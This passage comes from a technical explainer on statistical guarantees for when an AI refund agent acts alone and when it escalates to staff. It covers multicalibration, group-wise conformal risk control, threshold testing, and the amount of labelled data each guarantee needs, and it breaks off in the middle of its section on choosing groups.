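The agent pays the 2,500 requests with q = 0.98 and escalates the rest. It makes 50 errors, which is 0.5% of all requests and 2% of those it handled alone. But all 50 errors are on non-English requests, where the selective error is 20%. If C contains only functions that treat all requests alike, the only error-free rule is to escalate everything, so the agent also meets the condition on escalation. Multicalibration within each language group would reveal the problem, and a richer class C might too.

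Casacuberta and Kanade also tested the method on ten overlapping groups of synthetic data, each with roughly 400 examples. They multicalibrated one score across all the groups and abstained when the score was between 0.2 and 0.8. Over three runs, this rule handled 91% to 98% of the cases in each group, with error rates of 5.6% to 15.5%. It did about as well as the separate conformal predictors they trained for each group, which handled 80% to 99.8% of the cases with error rates of 7.8% to 16.9%.

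The paper also reports that multicalibration reduced the average squared error to 0.011 or less in every group, which doesn't fit the error rates above. A wrong prediction from a score of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2 has a squared error of at least 0.64, so even the group with the lowest error rate must have an average squared error of at least 0.034. The reported figures probably come from the data used to correct the scores.

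The errors in all ten groups stayed below 20%, as expected from a score that is calibrated in each group. The bound of ε/P(g) does not guarantee this, because at ε = 0.2 it is 100% or more for any group that makes up a fifth of the cases or less. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% for the non-English requests requires an overall limit of 0.05%, and at that limit the proof would require the score to be calibrated and multiaccurate to within about 3 in 100 million.

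## Setting a separate error limit for each group

An overall error limit protects a small group only if it is very strict. The retailer can instead give each group its own limit and set a separate threshold from that group's labelled examples. The guarantee holds even if the retailer doesn't repair a poor score first, but the agent will escalate more often.

The method is conformal risk control, applied to one group at a time. For each request, the loss is 1 if the agent acts alone and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. For a group with n labelled examples and a limit α, the retailer picks the lowest threshold at which

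(unreviewed errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no threshold qualifies, the whole group goes to staff. At a 2% limit, this happens to any group with fewer than 49 examples.

Suppose staff have checked 400 non-English requests and the limit is 2%. Since 2% of 401 is 8.02, the rule allows 7 errors. The retailer lists the actions the agent got wrong from highest score to lowest and sets the threshold just above the eighth score. If the seventh score is 0.968, the eighth is 0.961, and thresholds move in steps of 0.001, the threshold is 0.962. The scores of correct actions don't affect the threshold, but they determine how much work the agent can do at that threshold.

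### Why the limit holds

The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues adds the next non-English request, whose outcome nobody knows yet, to the 400 labelled ones.

1. Let t* be the lowest threshold at which the agent would make at most 8 unreviewed errors on all 401 requests. The retailer can't calculate t*, because it doesn't know the last outcome.
2. At the retailer's own threshold, the agent makes at most 7 errors on the 400, and so at most 8 on the 401. The retailer's threshold is therefore at least as high as t*.
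3. The order of the 401 requests has no effect on t*. By exchangeability, the new request is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is an unreviewed error at t* is at most 8/401, or 1.995%.
4. Raising the threshold from t* to the retailer's threshold can only remove unreviewed errors, so the chance there is also at most 1.995%.

*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) shows why this works within a group. Reordering only the non-English requests doesn't change which requests are in the group, so if all requests are exchangeable, those in the group are too. One of the paper's simulations had three equally common groups and a limit of 0.5 on the average loss, where each loss was between 0 and 4. With a single threshold for all groups, the average loss was 0.497 overall but 1.091 in the hardest group. Separate thresholds brought the average loss in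 each group close to 0.5.

They also calculate the exact error rate when no two scores tie. For the non-English requests it is 8/401, provided the agent would get well over 2% of them wrong if it acted on all of them. With 440 examples the limit still allows only 7 errors, so the rate falls to 8/441, or 1.81%, and the agent escalates slightly more than it needs to.

As with an overall limit, the guarantee holds only on average over labelled samples. If the retailer allows 7 errors in samples of 400 independent examples, the true error rate exceeds 2% for about 45% of samples. Allowing only 4 errors reduces that share to just under 10%.

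### Limiting selective error instead

The 2% limit applies only to the unreviewed-error rate. If an agent acts on 80 of the 400 labelled requests and gets 7 of those wrong, its unreviewed-error rate is 1.75% (7 of 400), which meets the limit, but its selective error is 8.75% (7 of 80).

The same formula can't limit selective error, because step 4 of the proof fails. To keep selective error below 5%, the retailer could assign a loss of 0.95 to each wrong action taken without review, −0.05 to each correct one and 0 to each escalation, and require an average loss of at most 0. But raising the threshold can turn a correct action into an escalation, which increases its loss from −0.05 to 0. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when losses can rise with the threshold, their method's expected loss can be close to the maximum, whatever limit is set.

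One suggestion is to replace each request's loss with the largest value it takes at the current threshold or any higher one. Here, that removes all credit for correct actions, because each has a loss of 0 once the threshold is high enough. Correct actions then can't offset the one error that the formula adds for the next request, so the agent escalates everything.

Two later papers find conditions under which such losses are manageable. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning that adding one example hardly changes the calibration result. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that with m thresholds to choose from and n examples, the expected loss exceeds the limit by an amount of order √(log m / n). With 100 thresholds and 400 examples, this is about 0.11 before constant factors, twice the retailer's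 5% limit.

A more practical approach is to test thresholds, as Cho and Sun did with their release rules. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives the general method. Suppose 240 of the 400 non-English examples score at least 0.97, and the agent got 5 of those wrong. If the true selective error at this threshold were 5%, the binomial formula gives a 1.8% chance of 5 or fewer errors. A retailer that tolerates a 10% chance of approving a bad threshold can therefore approve this one, and could have done so with up to 7 errors.

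Testing many thresholds gives more chances for a bad one to pass by luck. With 50 candidates, the simplest correction divides the 10% by 50, and the threshold of 0.97 can then have at most 3 errors and still pass. Fixed sequence testing avoids this correction. The retailer tests the thresholds in an order chosen before looking at the outcomes, usually from the highest down, and stops at the first failure. It can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the probability of that is at most 10%. The sequence has to start at a threshold that enough examples clear, or the first test fails and the agent escalates everything. In a test on 5,000 labelled photographs, the researchers left out thresholds at which the model answered fewer than 25.

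The retailer can also test one threshold for all groups and approve it only if it passes in every group. This needs no correction for the number of groups, because a threshold that breaks a group's limit can be approved only if it passes that group's test. If each group has its own threshold, the retailer has to divide the 10% among the groups for all the limits to hold at once.

### Requests that belong to several groups

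A $1,400 request in Portuguese has two thresholds, one for non-English requests and one for orders over $1,000. The simplest solution is to let the agent act only if the score clears the threshold of every group the request belongs to. Barber and colleagues use this cautious rule for prediction intervals. It keeps unreviewed errors within each group's limit, because any error it lets through in a group would also get through with that group's threshold alone.

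Suppose the threshold is 0.962 for non-English requests and 0.980 for orders over $1,000, and a month's non-English requests look like this:

| Non-English requests | Number | Handled alone at 0.962 | Errors | Handled alone under the strictest threshold | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 400 | 240 | 6 | 240 | 6 |
| Over $1,000 | 100 | 60 | 4 | 35 | 2 |
| All | 500 | 300 | 10 | 275 | 8 |

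The strictest threshold sends 25 more requests to staff and lowers the group's error rate to 1.6%, although the limit allows 2%. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) notes that this rule can be too conservative when the amount of noise varies between cases.

Limits on selective error aren't guaranteed to hold under this combination. If all 25 of the extra escalated actions had been correct, the selective error for non-English requests would have risen from 3.3% to 3.6%. To limit selective error in overlapping groups, the retailer has to test the combined rule itself.

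The list should also include "all requests", because limits on overlapping groups don't imply an overall limit. Suppose two groups of 100 requests share 90, and the agent makes two errors in each group, all outside the shared part. Each group's error rate is 2%, but the 110 requests together have four errors, a rate of 3.6%.

Splitting requests into one cell for each combination of groups would avoid conflicting thresholds, but ten groups can create 1,024 cells. Aldirawi and Guo compared the options on a task with three yes-or-no labels, and so eight possible answers. Their methods return a set of answers that should miss the right one at most 10% of the time, and a larger set corresponds to more escalation. With 100 labelled examples, a single overall threshold missed the right answer 12.1% of the time in a rare group. The counterpart of the strictest-threshold rule, which combines the sets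 from all the groups, missed it 6.2% of the time, with an average of 4.59 answers per set. Separate thresholds for the eight cells missed it 0.5% of the time, but averaged 6.30 answers per set because many cells had too few examples to rule out any answers.

### Calibrating the combined rule directly

The strictest-threshold rule leaves part of the limit unused because it sets each group's threshold without accounting for the extra caution from the other groups' thresholds. Aldirawi and Guo also study a method that calibrates the combined rule as a whole. The retailer first fixes the offsets between thresholds, for example setting the threshold for orders over $1,000 at 0.02 above the threshold for the rest. A single number t then determines all the thresholds. For each group, the retailer finds the lowest t at which the combined rule meets that group's limit, and it uses the highest of these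 values. The earlier proof still applies as long as the offsets come from separate data.

This method can waste less, but the most demanding group now determines t for every group. If one group has too few examples, the agent escalates every request, whereas under the strictest-threshold rule it escalates only that group's requests. The experiments show both effects. The table gives the average number of answers per set (lower is better).

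| Task | Combined sets from separate thresholds | Direct calibration, no offsets | Direct calibration, fitted offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels, groups defined by the true answer | 1.579 | 1.313 | 1.157 |
| Three labels, groups defined by the input | 1.321 | 1.325 | 1.688 |
| Grading eye disease from photographs | 2.322 | 2.518 | 3.57 to 4.99 |

In the first row, the loss is the number of labels that the closest answer in the set gets wrong. The combined set includes answers admitted by other groups' thresholds, and these can reduce the loss even when all the thresholds are equal. The worst group's loss was 0.362, below the limit of 0.5, and direct calibration used most of that margin. In the second row, the groups are recognisable in advance and need similar thresholds, so there is almost nothing to gain. Fitting offsets made the sets larger.

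The eye-disease data consist of 2,428 photographs graded on a five-point scale. The severe cases needed a very high threshold, which direct calibration also applied to the healthy eyes. When three-quarters of the labelled data went into fitting the offsets, too few severe examples were left in 98% of runs. Direct calibration then returned an average of 4.99 of the five grades, compared with 3.77 for the combined sets. Aldirawi and Guo could not verify the origin of the classifier's training data, so they treat these results as descriptive.

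The retailer's groups can be identified in advance, so the strictest-threshold rule leaves part of an error limit unused only where the thresholds differ. Those differences also make direct calibration inefficient, unless the offsets are good. The strictest-threshold rule is probably safer for a retailer with some small groups.

### Fitting all the thresholds in one regression

*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) fits the thresholds for all groups together. Each group gets a constant, and a request's threshold is a starting value plus the constants of all the groups it belongs to. The method is for prediction sets, but it also works for escalation. Let s be the confidence score if the action was wrong and 0 if it was correct. Ties aside, the agent makes an unreviewed error exactly when s is above the threshold.

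The constants minimise the pinball loss. At a 2% limit, the loss for a request is 0.98 × (s − t) if s is above its threshold t, and 0.02 × (t − s) if s is below it. Suppose a share e of a group's requests have s above the threshold. Raising the group's constant by a small amount d lowers the group's average loss by 0.98 × e × d through those requests and raises it by 0.02 × (1 − e) × d through the rest. The two amounts are equal only when e is 2%, so at the minimum every group has an error rate of 2%, however the groups overlap.

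This is the counterpart of multiaccuracy for thresholds. Jung and colleagues also give a counterpart of multicalibration, which requires the 2% rate among the requests in each group that have the same threshold. Both guarantees are approximate and hold with high probability for the sample in hand, but the proofs assume that s is spread smoothly, while for refunds it is 0 for every correct action. Duchi removes this assumption and shows that the excess over the limit α is at most of order

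√(α × K log n / (n × P(g))),

plus a term that shrinks faster, for all K groups at once. Here n counts all labelled requests and P(g) is the group's share.

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gets a sharper result, on average over samples, by repeating the regression for each new case. The retailer would add a new refund request to the labelled ones as if the agent had got it wrong, refit the constants, and let the agent act only if the score is above the new threshold. With some randomisation, the prediction sets contain the right answer at exactly the target rate in every group. Without it, the rate can exceed the target by up to K / ((n + 1) × P(g)). For example, with a 98% target, K = 3 groups and n = 8,000 labelled cases, the rate in a group with a share P(g) of 5% is between 98% and 98.75%. In the paper's simulations, the single regression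 of Jung and colleagues could fall well short of its target even with fairly large samples. Duchi points out that refitting can be slow and that methods of this type can't guarantee the error rate for the particular sample used.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends the single regression to groups that depend on the true answer and to uncertain membership, such as an 80% chance that a customer is new. The gap between the actual and target error rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the average number of examples per group, and no method can improve on this rate in general. The gap can still be large. In Aldirawi and Guo's three-label task, this method missed the right answer 13.3% to 14.0% of the time with 6,400 examples, against a target of 10%.

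Some groups are known in the labelled data but not when the agent decides, such as requests that later turn out to be fraudulent. The retailer could calculate a threshold from past fraud cases, but would have to apply it to every request. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the prediction sets that minimise the average squared gap between each group's error rate and the target. The minimum can be above zero, so an individual group can still exceed its limit.

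| Method | Groups | Guarantee | Refit for each case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest threshold, Barber and colleagues | Overlapping, known in advance | Average over samples, often too cautious | No |
| Direct calibration, Aldirawi and Guo | Overlapping, may depend on the answer | Average over samples, for any loss that caution can't increase | No |
| Jung and colleagues | Overlapping, known in advance | High probability, approximate, optionally at each threshold | No |
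| Duchi | Overlapping, known in advance | High probability, approximate, all groups at once | No |
| Gibbs and colleagues | Overlapping, known in advance | Average over samples, exact with randomisation | Yes |
| Bairaktari and colleagues | Overlapping or uncertain, may depend on the answer | High probability, approximate | No |
| Bao and colleagues | Known only in the labelled data | Small average squared gap | No |

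Applied to refunds, all of these methods control the unreviewed-error rate, not selective error.

### One limit or any threshold

With realistic tolerances, a separate threshold for each group limits errors much more tightly than a multicalibrated score does. If the multicalibration error is 0.003 and a group makes up 5% of cases, the group's rate of unreviewed errors can be 6 percentage points higher than the scores predict, which is three times the 2% limit. With 400 examples from the group, conformal risk control keeps that rate below 2% on average, however poor the score is.

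But the thresholds are specific to that limit, so the retailer has to calculate new ones if it wants 1% instead. The proof applies only if the retailer chooses the limit before looking at the labelled outcomes. The retailer also can't use the thresholds to forecast costs, which it could do with a multicalibrated score.

Equal limits can also raise costs. Even with a perfectly calibrated score, a group with many high-scoring requests reaches its 2% limit at a higher threshold than a group with few. Suppose the threshold is 0.98 in one group and 0.93 in another, an error costs 100, and a review costs 5. In the first group, a request scored 0.97 goes to staff at a cost of 5, although acting would cost 3 on average. In the second group, the agent acts on a request scored 0.94 at an expected cost of 6, although a review would cost 5.

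The retailer can combine the two approaches by multicalibrating the score on one set of labelled examples and setting group thresholds on another. The agent then acts only if the score is at least 0.95 and clears the threshold of every group the request belongs to. This rule keeps unreviewed errors within every limit and avoids actions that cost more than a review. The retailer can change the 0.95 when its costs change.

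## How much labelled data the guarantees need

Labelling each example takes staff time, and the number of examples the retailer needs depends mainly on how it uses them. It can check a finished rule with a few hundred examples per group, but learning a score that is calibrated in every group can take millions.

### Checking a fixed rule

Suppose the retailer has fixed its score and threshold and wants to show that selective error is below 1%. Staff check n randomly chosen requests that the agent handled alone, and find no errors. If the true selective error were 1% or more, the chance of this would be at most 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, so

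n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 requests. For small limits α, the answer is roughly 3/α, so a limit of 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

A good agent can fail this test. If its true selective error is 0.2%, it gets through 299 requests without an error only 55% of the time. The retailer can decide beforehand to tolerate a few errors, but then it has to check more requests to keep the same confidence.

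| Errors allowed | Requests to check | Chance of passing with a true selective error of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 98% |

With 20 groups, the number of labelled requests needed depends on how the retailer uses the results. If it will deploy the rule only when every group passes, no correction is needed and 299 requests per group are enough. If it approves groups one by one and wants 95% confidence that none of the approved ones breaks the limit, it has to divide the allowed 5% risk among the 20 tests. Each test then gets 0.25% and takes 597 requests without an error. This requirement grows slowly with the number of groups, and 200 groups would take 826 requests each.

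The harder part is finding enough requests from small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the agent's requests, staff would have to check a random sample of about 59,700 to get 597 from that group. The retailer can recognise which requests belong to each group, so staff can check just 597 from each, or at most 11,940 for 20 groups. But if the agent handles 6,000 requests a month, only about 60 come from the 1% group, so collecting 597 takes about ten months.

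deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calculates the same price for a regulator's audit, using a simulated agent and a 5% limit on failures. The agent fails on 15% of tasks in a group that makes up 1% of all tasks, and on 2% of the rest. An audit of 400 random tasks approves it 85% of the time. To approve a group with a true failure rate of 2% at least 80% of the time, the auditor needs 312 tasks from that group, or 31,200 random tasks. Looking at the group's share of the 400 tasks doesn't help. Even a group that makes up a tenth of all tasks contributes only about 40, and at deVadoss's confidence level of 97.5%, it takes 72 tasks without a failure to show a rate below 5%.

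Whenever the retailer changes the model or the threshold, it has to check again, and each check is another chance to approve a bad rule. deVadoss simulated 24 successive checks of 400 tasks each, where some rules had a failure rate exactly at the limit. With the same test every time, at least one of these rules passed in 23% of runs. Halving the permitted chance of a mistake with each successive check reduced this to 1%, but good rules then passed only 21% of the time, down from 94%. The retailer can avoid that loss by checking more requests each time. For a 1% limit and no errors, each halving adds about 69 requests, so the number needed rises from 368 at the first check to 988 at the tenth.

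### The minimum for a group's own threshold

Conformal risk control sends all of a group's cases to staff if the group has too few labelled examples. At a risk limit of 1%, each group needs at least 99.

The minimum is 99 examples, about a third of 299, because the guarantee holds only on average over labelled samples. If the retailer sets a threshold that allows no errors among 99 examples, the true unreviewed-error rate can still exceed 1% for up to 37% of samples of that size (0.99⁹⁹). Allowing no errors among 299 examples reduces this to 5%.

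Aldirawi and Guo prove that no cleverer formula can get below 99 if it is deterministic and uses only the group's own examples. Suppose staff check 60 non-English requests and find that the agent would get all of them right. A rule that responds by letting the agent act on scores above some threshold t breaks the limit in the following case:

1. Take 61 requests, of which the agent gets 60 right and one wrong, with a score above t for the wrong one. Put them in random order, so that they are exchangeable.
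2. With probability 1/61, the wrong one comes last. The rule then sees 60 correct examples and sets its threshold at t, and the agent makes an error on the next request.
3. The error rate is therefore at least 1/61, or 1.6%, which is above the limit.

A rule that stays within the limit for every possible population must therefore escalate everything, even when all 60 examples are correct. Aldirawi and Guo show that if the rule also ignores the order of the examples and can choose any threshold in an interval, it must escalate everything regardless of what the 60 examples look like.

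This barrier applies to the worst-case population, not necessarily the retailer's, and it doesn't cover random rules. After 60 correct examples, the retailer could let the agent act on a random 61% of requests, because 0.61 × 1/61 is 1%. If any of the 60 were wrong, staff would handle every request. The retailer could also use examples from other groups, but then the guarantee would depend on how similar the groups are. Otherwise, it has to collect more examples, merge the group with another or accept a higher limit, such as 5%, which requires at least 19 examples.

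### Learning a multicalibrated score

Calibration without groups takes little data. The retailer can give every request the same score, the agent's overall success rate, and estimating that rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² labelled examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³. For ε = 0.01, that is a million examples instead of 10,000. These rates show how the amount of data needed grows as ε shrinks, but they leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so the actual numbers may differ.

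The exponent of 3 comes from a trade-off between rounding error and chance error. Rounding the score to K values introduces an error of up to about 1/K. Each value has only about n/K examples, so chance errors in the K success rates add up to about √(K/n). The two errors are equal when K is n^(1/3), and the total is then of order 1/n^(1/3). To reach an error of ε, the retailer therefore needs about 1/ε³ examples.

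To show that no method can do better in general, the paper constructs a difficult population. In terms of refunds, suppose requests come in m equally common types, ordered so that the agent's success rate rises from each type to the next like a staircase. Each step is shifted up or down by an amount of order 1/m, and nobody knows the pattern of shifts. The proof, in outline, has four steps:

1. Because the success rates rise, any score v is too high for all the types up to some point and too low for all the types after it.
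2. The list of groups is short, but combinations of its groups can imitate every such split. A score with a small bias in every group therefore can't offset overconfidence in some types with underconfidence in others. It has to be close to the true success rate for most types.
3. Anyone who has such a score can read off the pattern of shifts.
4. Detecting a shift of 1/m in one success rate takes about m² examples of that type, so finding the pattern for all m types takes about m³ examples.

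When m is close to 1/ε, this again gives 1/ε³. Ordinary calibration doesn't need this much labelled data because a constant score satisfies it without containing any information about the types.

Researchers took years to find a method that reaches this rate. By the same measure, the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs about 1/ε⁷ examples. Gupta and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε⁴ in 2022, and an algorithm that Noarov and colleagues published in 2025 leads to 1/ε³. For ε = 0.01, these rates correspond to about 100 trillion, 100 million and one million examples.

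The last two methods produce random scores, so two identical requests could get different treatment. Simply fixing the random draws in advance can ruin the calibration. Suppose half of all requests are identical and always fail, and the other half are identical and always succeed. A random score gives the first kind 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second kind. This score is perfectly calibrated, but any fixed choice between 1/3 and 2/3 for each kind has a calibration error of at least 1/6. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* solves the problem by restricting the random scores to a narrower range for requests that appear often in the data, before fixing the draws. The result is a deterministic score from about

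(1/ε + ln K) / ε²

examples, where K is now the number of groups. For ε = 0.01, 1/ε is 100, while ln K is only 14 for a million groups. A long list of groups therefore adds little to the amount of data.

The guarantees can need more labelled data if the list of groups is too long to check one by one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies algorithms whose only access to the list is through a learning program that returns the group that best fits a given pattern. The paper's algorithm needs about d/ε³ examples, where d is the VC dimension of the list, while an algorithm that checks every group needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². In the earlier example with 438,480 groups, d is at most 18, so for ε = 0.01 the first needs at most about 18 million examples and the second at most about 1.2 million. Once d reaches about 1/ε, no algorithm limited to a reasonable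 number of queries to the learning program can avoid needing the extra examples.

Short lists of groups are also an exception. If the number of groups K stays fixed as ε shrinks, the groups divide the requests into at most 2^K cells, and using each cell's average success rate as its score takes about 2^K/ε² examples. For three groups and ε = 0.01, that is 80,000 instead of a million, and this method needs fewer examples for up to six groups. But every request in a cell then gets the same score, so the retailer can't use the score to pick out the difficult ones within a cell. To keep the information in the agent's own confidence, the retailer has to treat each combination of cell and confidence level separately, which takes more data.

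### What the weaker conditions cost

Multicalibration needs many labelled examples because it amounts to a very large number of tests. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* shows that a score can pass any list of N sample-access tests, within ε, using about ln N / ε² examples. Expressing one group's multicalibration error this way takes a test for every way of assigning a plus or a minus to each score level. With 1/ε levels, that is 2^(1/ε) tests per group. The logarithm of this number is proportional to 1/ε, which adds a factor of 1/ε to the number of examples needed.

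An escalation rule needs far fewer tests. If the retailer wants to limit overconfidence above each of 20 possible thresholds in each of 20 groups, it needs 400 tests, and ln 400 is about 6. For ε = 0.01, the rate gives about 60,000 examples instead of a million. Multiaccuracy needs only one test per group.

The same result improves on the original bounds for low-degree multicalibration, which uses a few weights that vary smoothly with the score. For a yes-or-no outcome, Gopalan and colleagues bounded the data needed at a rate of 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε¹² for getting the same guarantee through full multicalibration. The newer rate is 1/ε² with a fixed number of weights and groups. Gopalan and colleagues' comparison is still useful when there are more than two outcomes, for example if the score distinguishes a correct refund, a wrong amount and a wrong customer. In their bounds, the data needed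 grows in proportion to the number of outcomes for a low-degree condition, but exponentially for full multicalibration. They also saw an advantage for the low-degree condition in a partly synthetic experiment with only a few thousand examples.

Calibrated multiaccuracy needs more labelled examples than calibration or multiaccuracy alone. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* proved that a deterministic score needs at least about 1/ε^(5/2) examples, again by hiding a pattern of small shifts that an accurate score would reveal. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) settled the exact rate in November. With a moderate number of groups, it is 1/ε^(5/2) for random scores and about 1/ε^(8/3) for deterministic ones.

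Random scores have an advantage because of how they are rounded. Suppose the score is 0.93 and the nearest permitted values are 0.90 and 0.95. Choosing 0.95 with probability 0.6 and 0.90 otherwise keeps the average at 0.93, so rounding doesn't harm multiaccuracy. It still affects calibration, but Lu and colleagues space the K permitted values so that the errors from neighbouring intervals almost cancel. This reduces the rounding error from 1/K to 1/K². Balancing 1/K² against √(K/n) gives an error of 1/n^(2/5), which leads to the exponent of 5/2. Their method for deterministic scores can take exponential time, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.

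Predicting more than a success rate takes more labelled data. A retailer might want to know the loss that only 5% of wrong refunds exceed, and the average loss beyond that point. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that k linked quantities of this kind take about 1/ε^(k+2) examples, for k of at least 2. The score is then a list of k numbers, and the number of cells grows as 1/ε^k. The quantities often have to be predicted together. Suppose two types of refund are equally common, and one always loses $1 while the other always loses $2. The variance is zero within each type but 0.25 across both, so no score for the variance alone can be right for each type and for the two combined.

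| Condition | Rate | Examples at ε = 0.01 | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, or multiaccuracy | 1/ε² | 10,000 | × 4 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random score | 1/ε^(5/2) | 100,000 | × 5.7 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic score | 1/ε^(8/3) | 215,000 | × 6.3 |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1 million | × 8 |
| Multicalibration, two linked quantities | 1/ε⁴ | 100 million | × 16 |
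| Multicalibration, three linked quantities | 1/ε⁵ | 10 billion | × 32 |

The number of tests is a crude measure, because many tests may be nearly identical. For outcome indistinguishability with N tests that don't see the score, Dwork and colleagues showed that about ln N / ε⁴ examples are enough. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) replaces ln N with the fat-shattering dimension, which extends the VC dimension to functions with more than two values and can be finite even for infinitely many tests.

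The amount of labelled data needed can be estimated more precisely if the retailer knows how common each kind of request is and has a set of candidate scores that includes the true probabilities. It then depends on the metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of tests needed to represent the whole list of tests. One test can represent another if they give nearly the same result for every candidate. For example, if the retailer already knows that the agent is always right on half of the requests, tests that look only at that half require no labelled data, however many there are. An equally long list of tests on the other half may require a lot.

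### Small groups need a very small error

To keep the extra selective error in a group to one percentage point, a multicalibrated score needs ε = 0.01 × P(g and acted on). For the non-English requests, P(g and acted on) is 0.03, so ε must be 0.0003. The table compares the resulting rates with a direct check of a fixed rule, which needs 299 handled requests from the group without an error.

| Share of requests in the group and handled alone | ε needed | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ | Requests needed for a direct check |
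|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 1 million | 1 billion | 2,990 |
| 0.03 | 0.0003 | 11 million | 37 billion | 9,967 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 million | 1 trillion | 29,900 |

At 10,000 requests a month, collecting 37 billion would take about 300,000 years. The simplest bound in the first multicalibration paper, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, is even less encouraging. It grows as 1/(αγ)⁶, where α is the permitted error and γ is the size of the smallest group, although they also showed how to improve it.

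These figures describe the worst case and don't predict how much data the retailer will need. The lower bound means that some population is this difficult, but real requests may not resemble a staircase with hidden shifts. Suppose the agent is right about 90% of the time, its score has 20 levels, and three overlapping groups create eight combinations, for a total of 160 cells. If the cells are equally full and the retailer gives each one its observed success rate, the remaining biases add up to about 0.24 × √(160/n) on average. This falls to 0.01 at about 92,000 examples, roughly a tenth of the number the worst-case rate gives.

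Small groups need so much data mostly because the guarantee relies on one overall error for every group and score level at once. Suppose instead that the retailer only wants to know the average overconfidence above one threshold in one group, and that the selective error there is about 5%. Estimating it to within one percentage point, with one-sided 95% confidence, takes about 1,300 handled requests from the group. Collecting that many non-English requests takes about 43,000 requests in total, or a little over four months.

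### Why checking is cheaper than learning

Checking a fixed rule takes less data than multicalibrating a score, because the check estimates only one rate per group, while the score has to be right at every level. That rate is also close to zero, which makes it easier to estimate. Showing that a rate is below 1% can take 299 examples, but measuring a rate near 50% to within one percentage point takes about 9,600. However, a check doesn't fix a rule that fails in one group. The retailer has to change the rule and then test the new version, using fresh examples unless it planned a sequence of tests in advance.

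Checking a whole score saves much less data. Okoroafor shows that estimating the multicalibration error of a score with m values, to within ε, takes about (d + m)/ε² examples. An escalation rule can be treated as a score with two values, one for requests the agent handles and one for the rest. With 20 groups, d is at most 4, so the rate for this two-valued score is 60,000 examples at ε = 0.01. With 100 score levels, it is about a million, the same as for learning a new score.

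Calculating the multicalibration error of a given score can also be harder than learning. Okoroafor proves that even approximating it is NP-hard for some lists of groups that are easy to search for a single pattern. A regulator that wants to cover every group a small decision tree could describe might have this problem, but a retailer with 20 named groups doesn't, because it can calculate the error for each group separately.

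### When several steps count as one example

All these numbers assume that the examples are independent, or at least exchangeable. An agent may take ten steps to handle one refund, such as reading the message, finding the order and checking the policy. If it finds the wrong order at the second step, the remaining steps will probably be wrong too. Suppose staff check every step of 30 such requests and find no errors. That is 300 steps but only 30 independent examples, so at 95% confidence it shows only that fewer than 9.5% of requests contain an error.

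Survey statisticians use a standard formula for partly correlated observations. If n steps come in runs of b steps each, and the correlation between two steps in the same run is ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

independent steps when estimating an average. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 steps are worth 55, and with ρ = 0.1 they are worth 158. The retailer rarely knows ρ, so it is safer to count whole requests. If one customer sends five messages about the same order, those should probably count as one example too.

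*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies conformal risk control by treating an agent's entire run, from the request to the final answer, as one example with a single score and a single loss. The runs must be exchangeable, but the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way. A 1% limit therefore requires at least 99 complete runs.

Counting steps instead of requests can also produce the wrong error rate. *G-CARB* (2026) calls this a control-unit mismatch, because harmful steps can be rare even when many requests contain one. If the agent takes 20 steps per request and one request in five contains a single harmful step, only 1% of steps are harmful. A 1% limit on harmful steps would therefore allow harm in 20% of requests, however many steps staff had checked.

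The number of useful examples falls further if the retailer gives some of them less weight, for instance because they predate a policy change. Opoku and Banahene measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each run. If 100 recent runs have full weight and 300 older ones have a tenth of that, the 400 runs count as only 164.

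## Choosing the groups for an AI agent's tasks

The methods described so far protect only the groups that the retailer lists or that an algorithm can search. Non-English requests and orders over $1,000 are obvious candidates, but a refund message could belong to thousands of other groups. Developers of language-model systems have four main ways to define these groups.

| Groups based on | Refund example | Main difficulty |
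|---|---|---|
| Attributes of the person affected | Customers over 70 | The retailer may not record them |
| Type of task | Damaged goods, late parcels | Someone has to define the types |
| Clusters of similar messages | Messages about faulty chargers | A cluster may not match any group people care about |
| Questions that a model answers | "Does the customer mention an earlier complaint?" | The model can be wrong, and each answer adds cost and delay |

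An agent's actions can also be grouped, for example by the role of an argument in a tool call.

### Clusters and model-assigned categories

In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) tested two of these approaches on six question-answering datasets with four language models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. The confidence score was the probability a model gave to "True" rather than "False" when asked whether an answer was correct.

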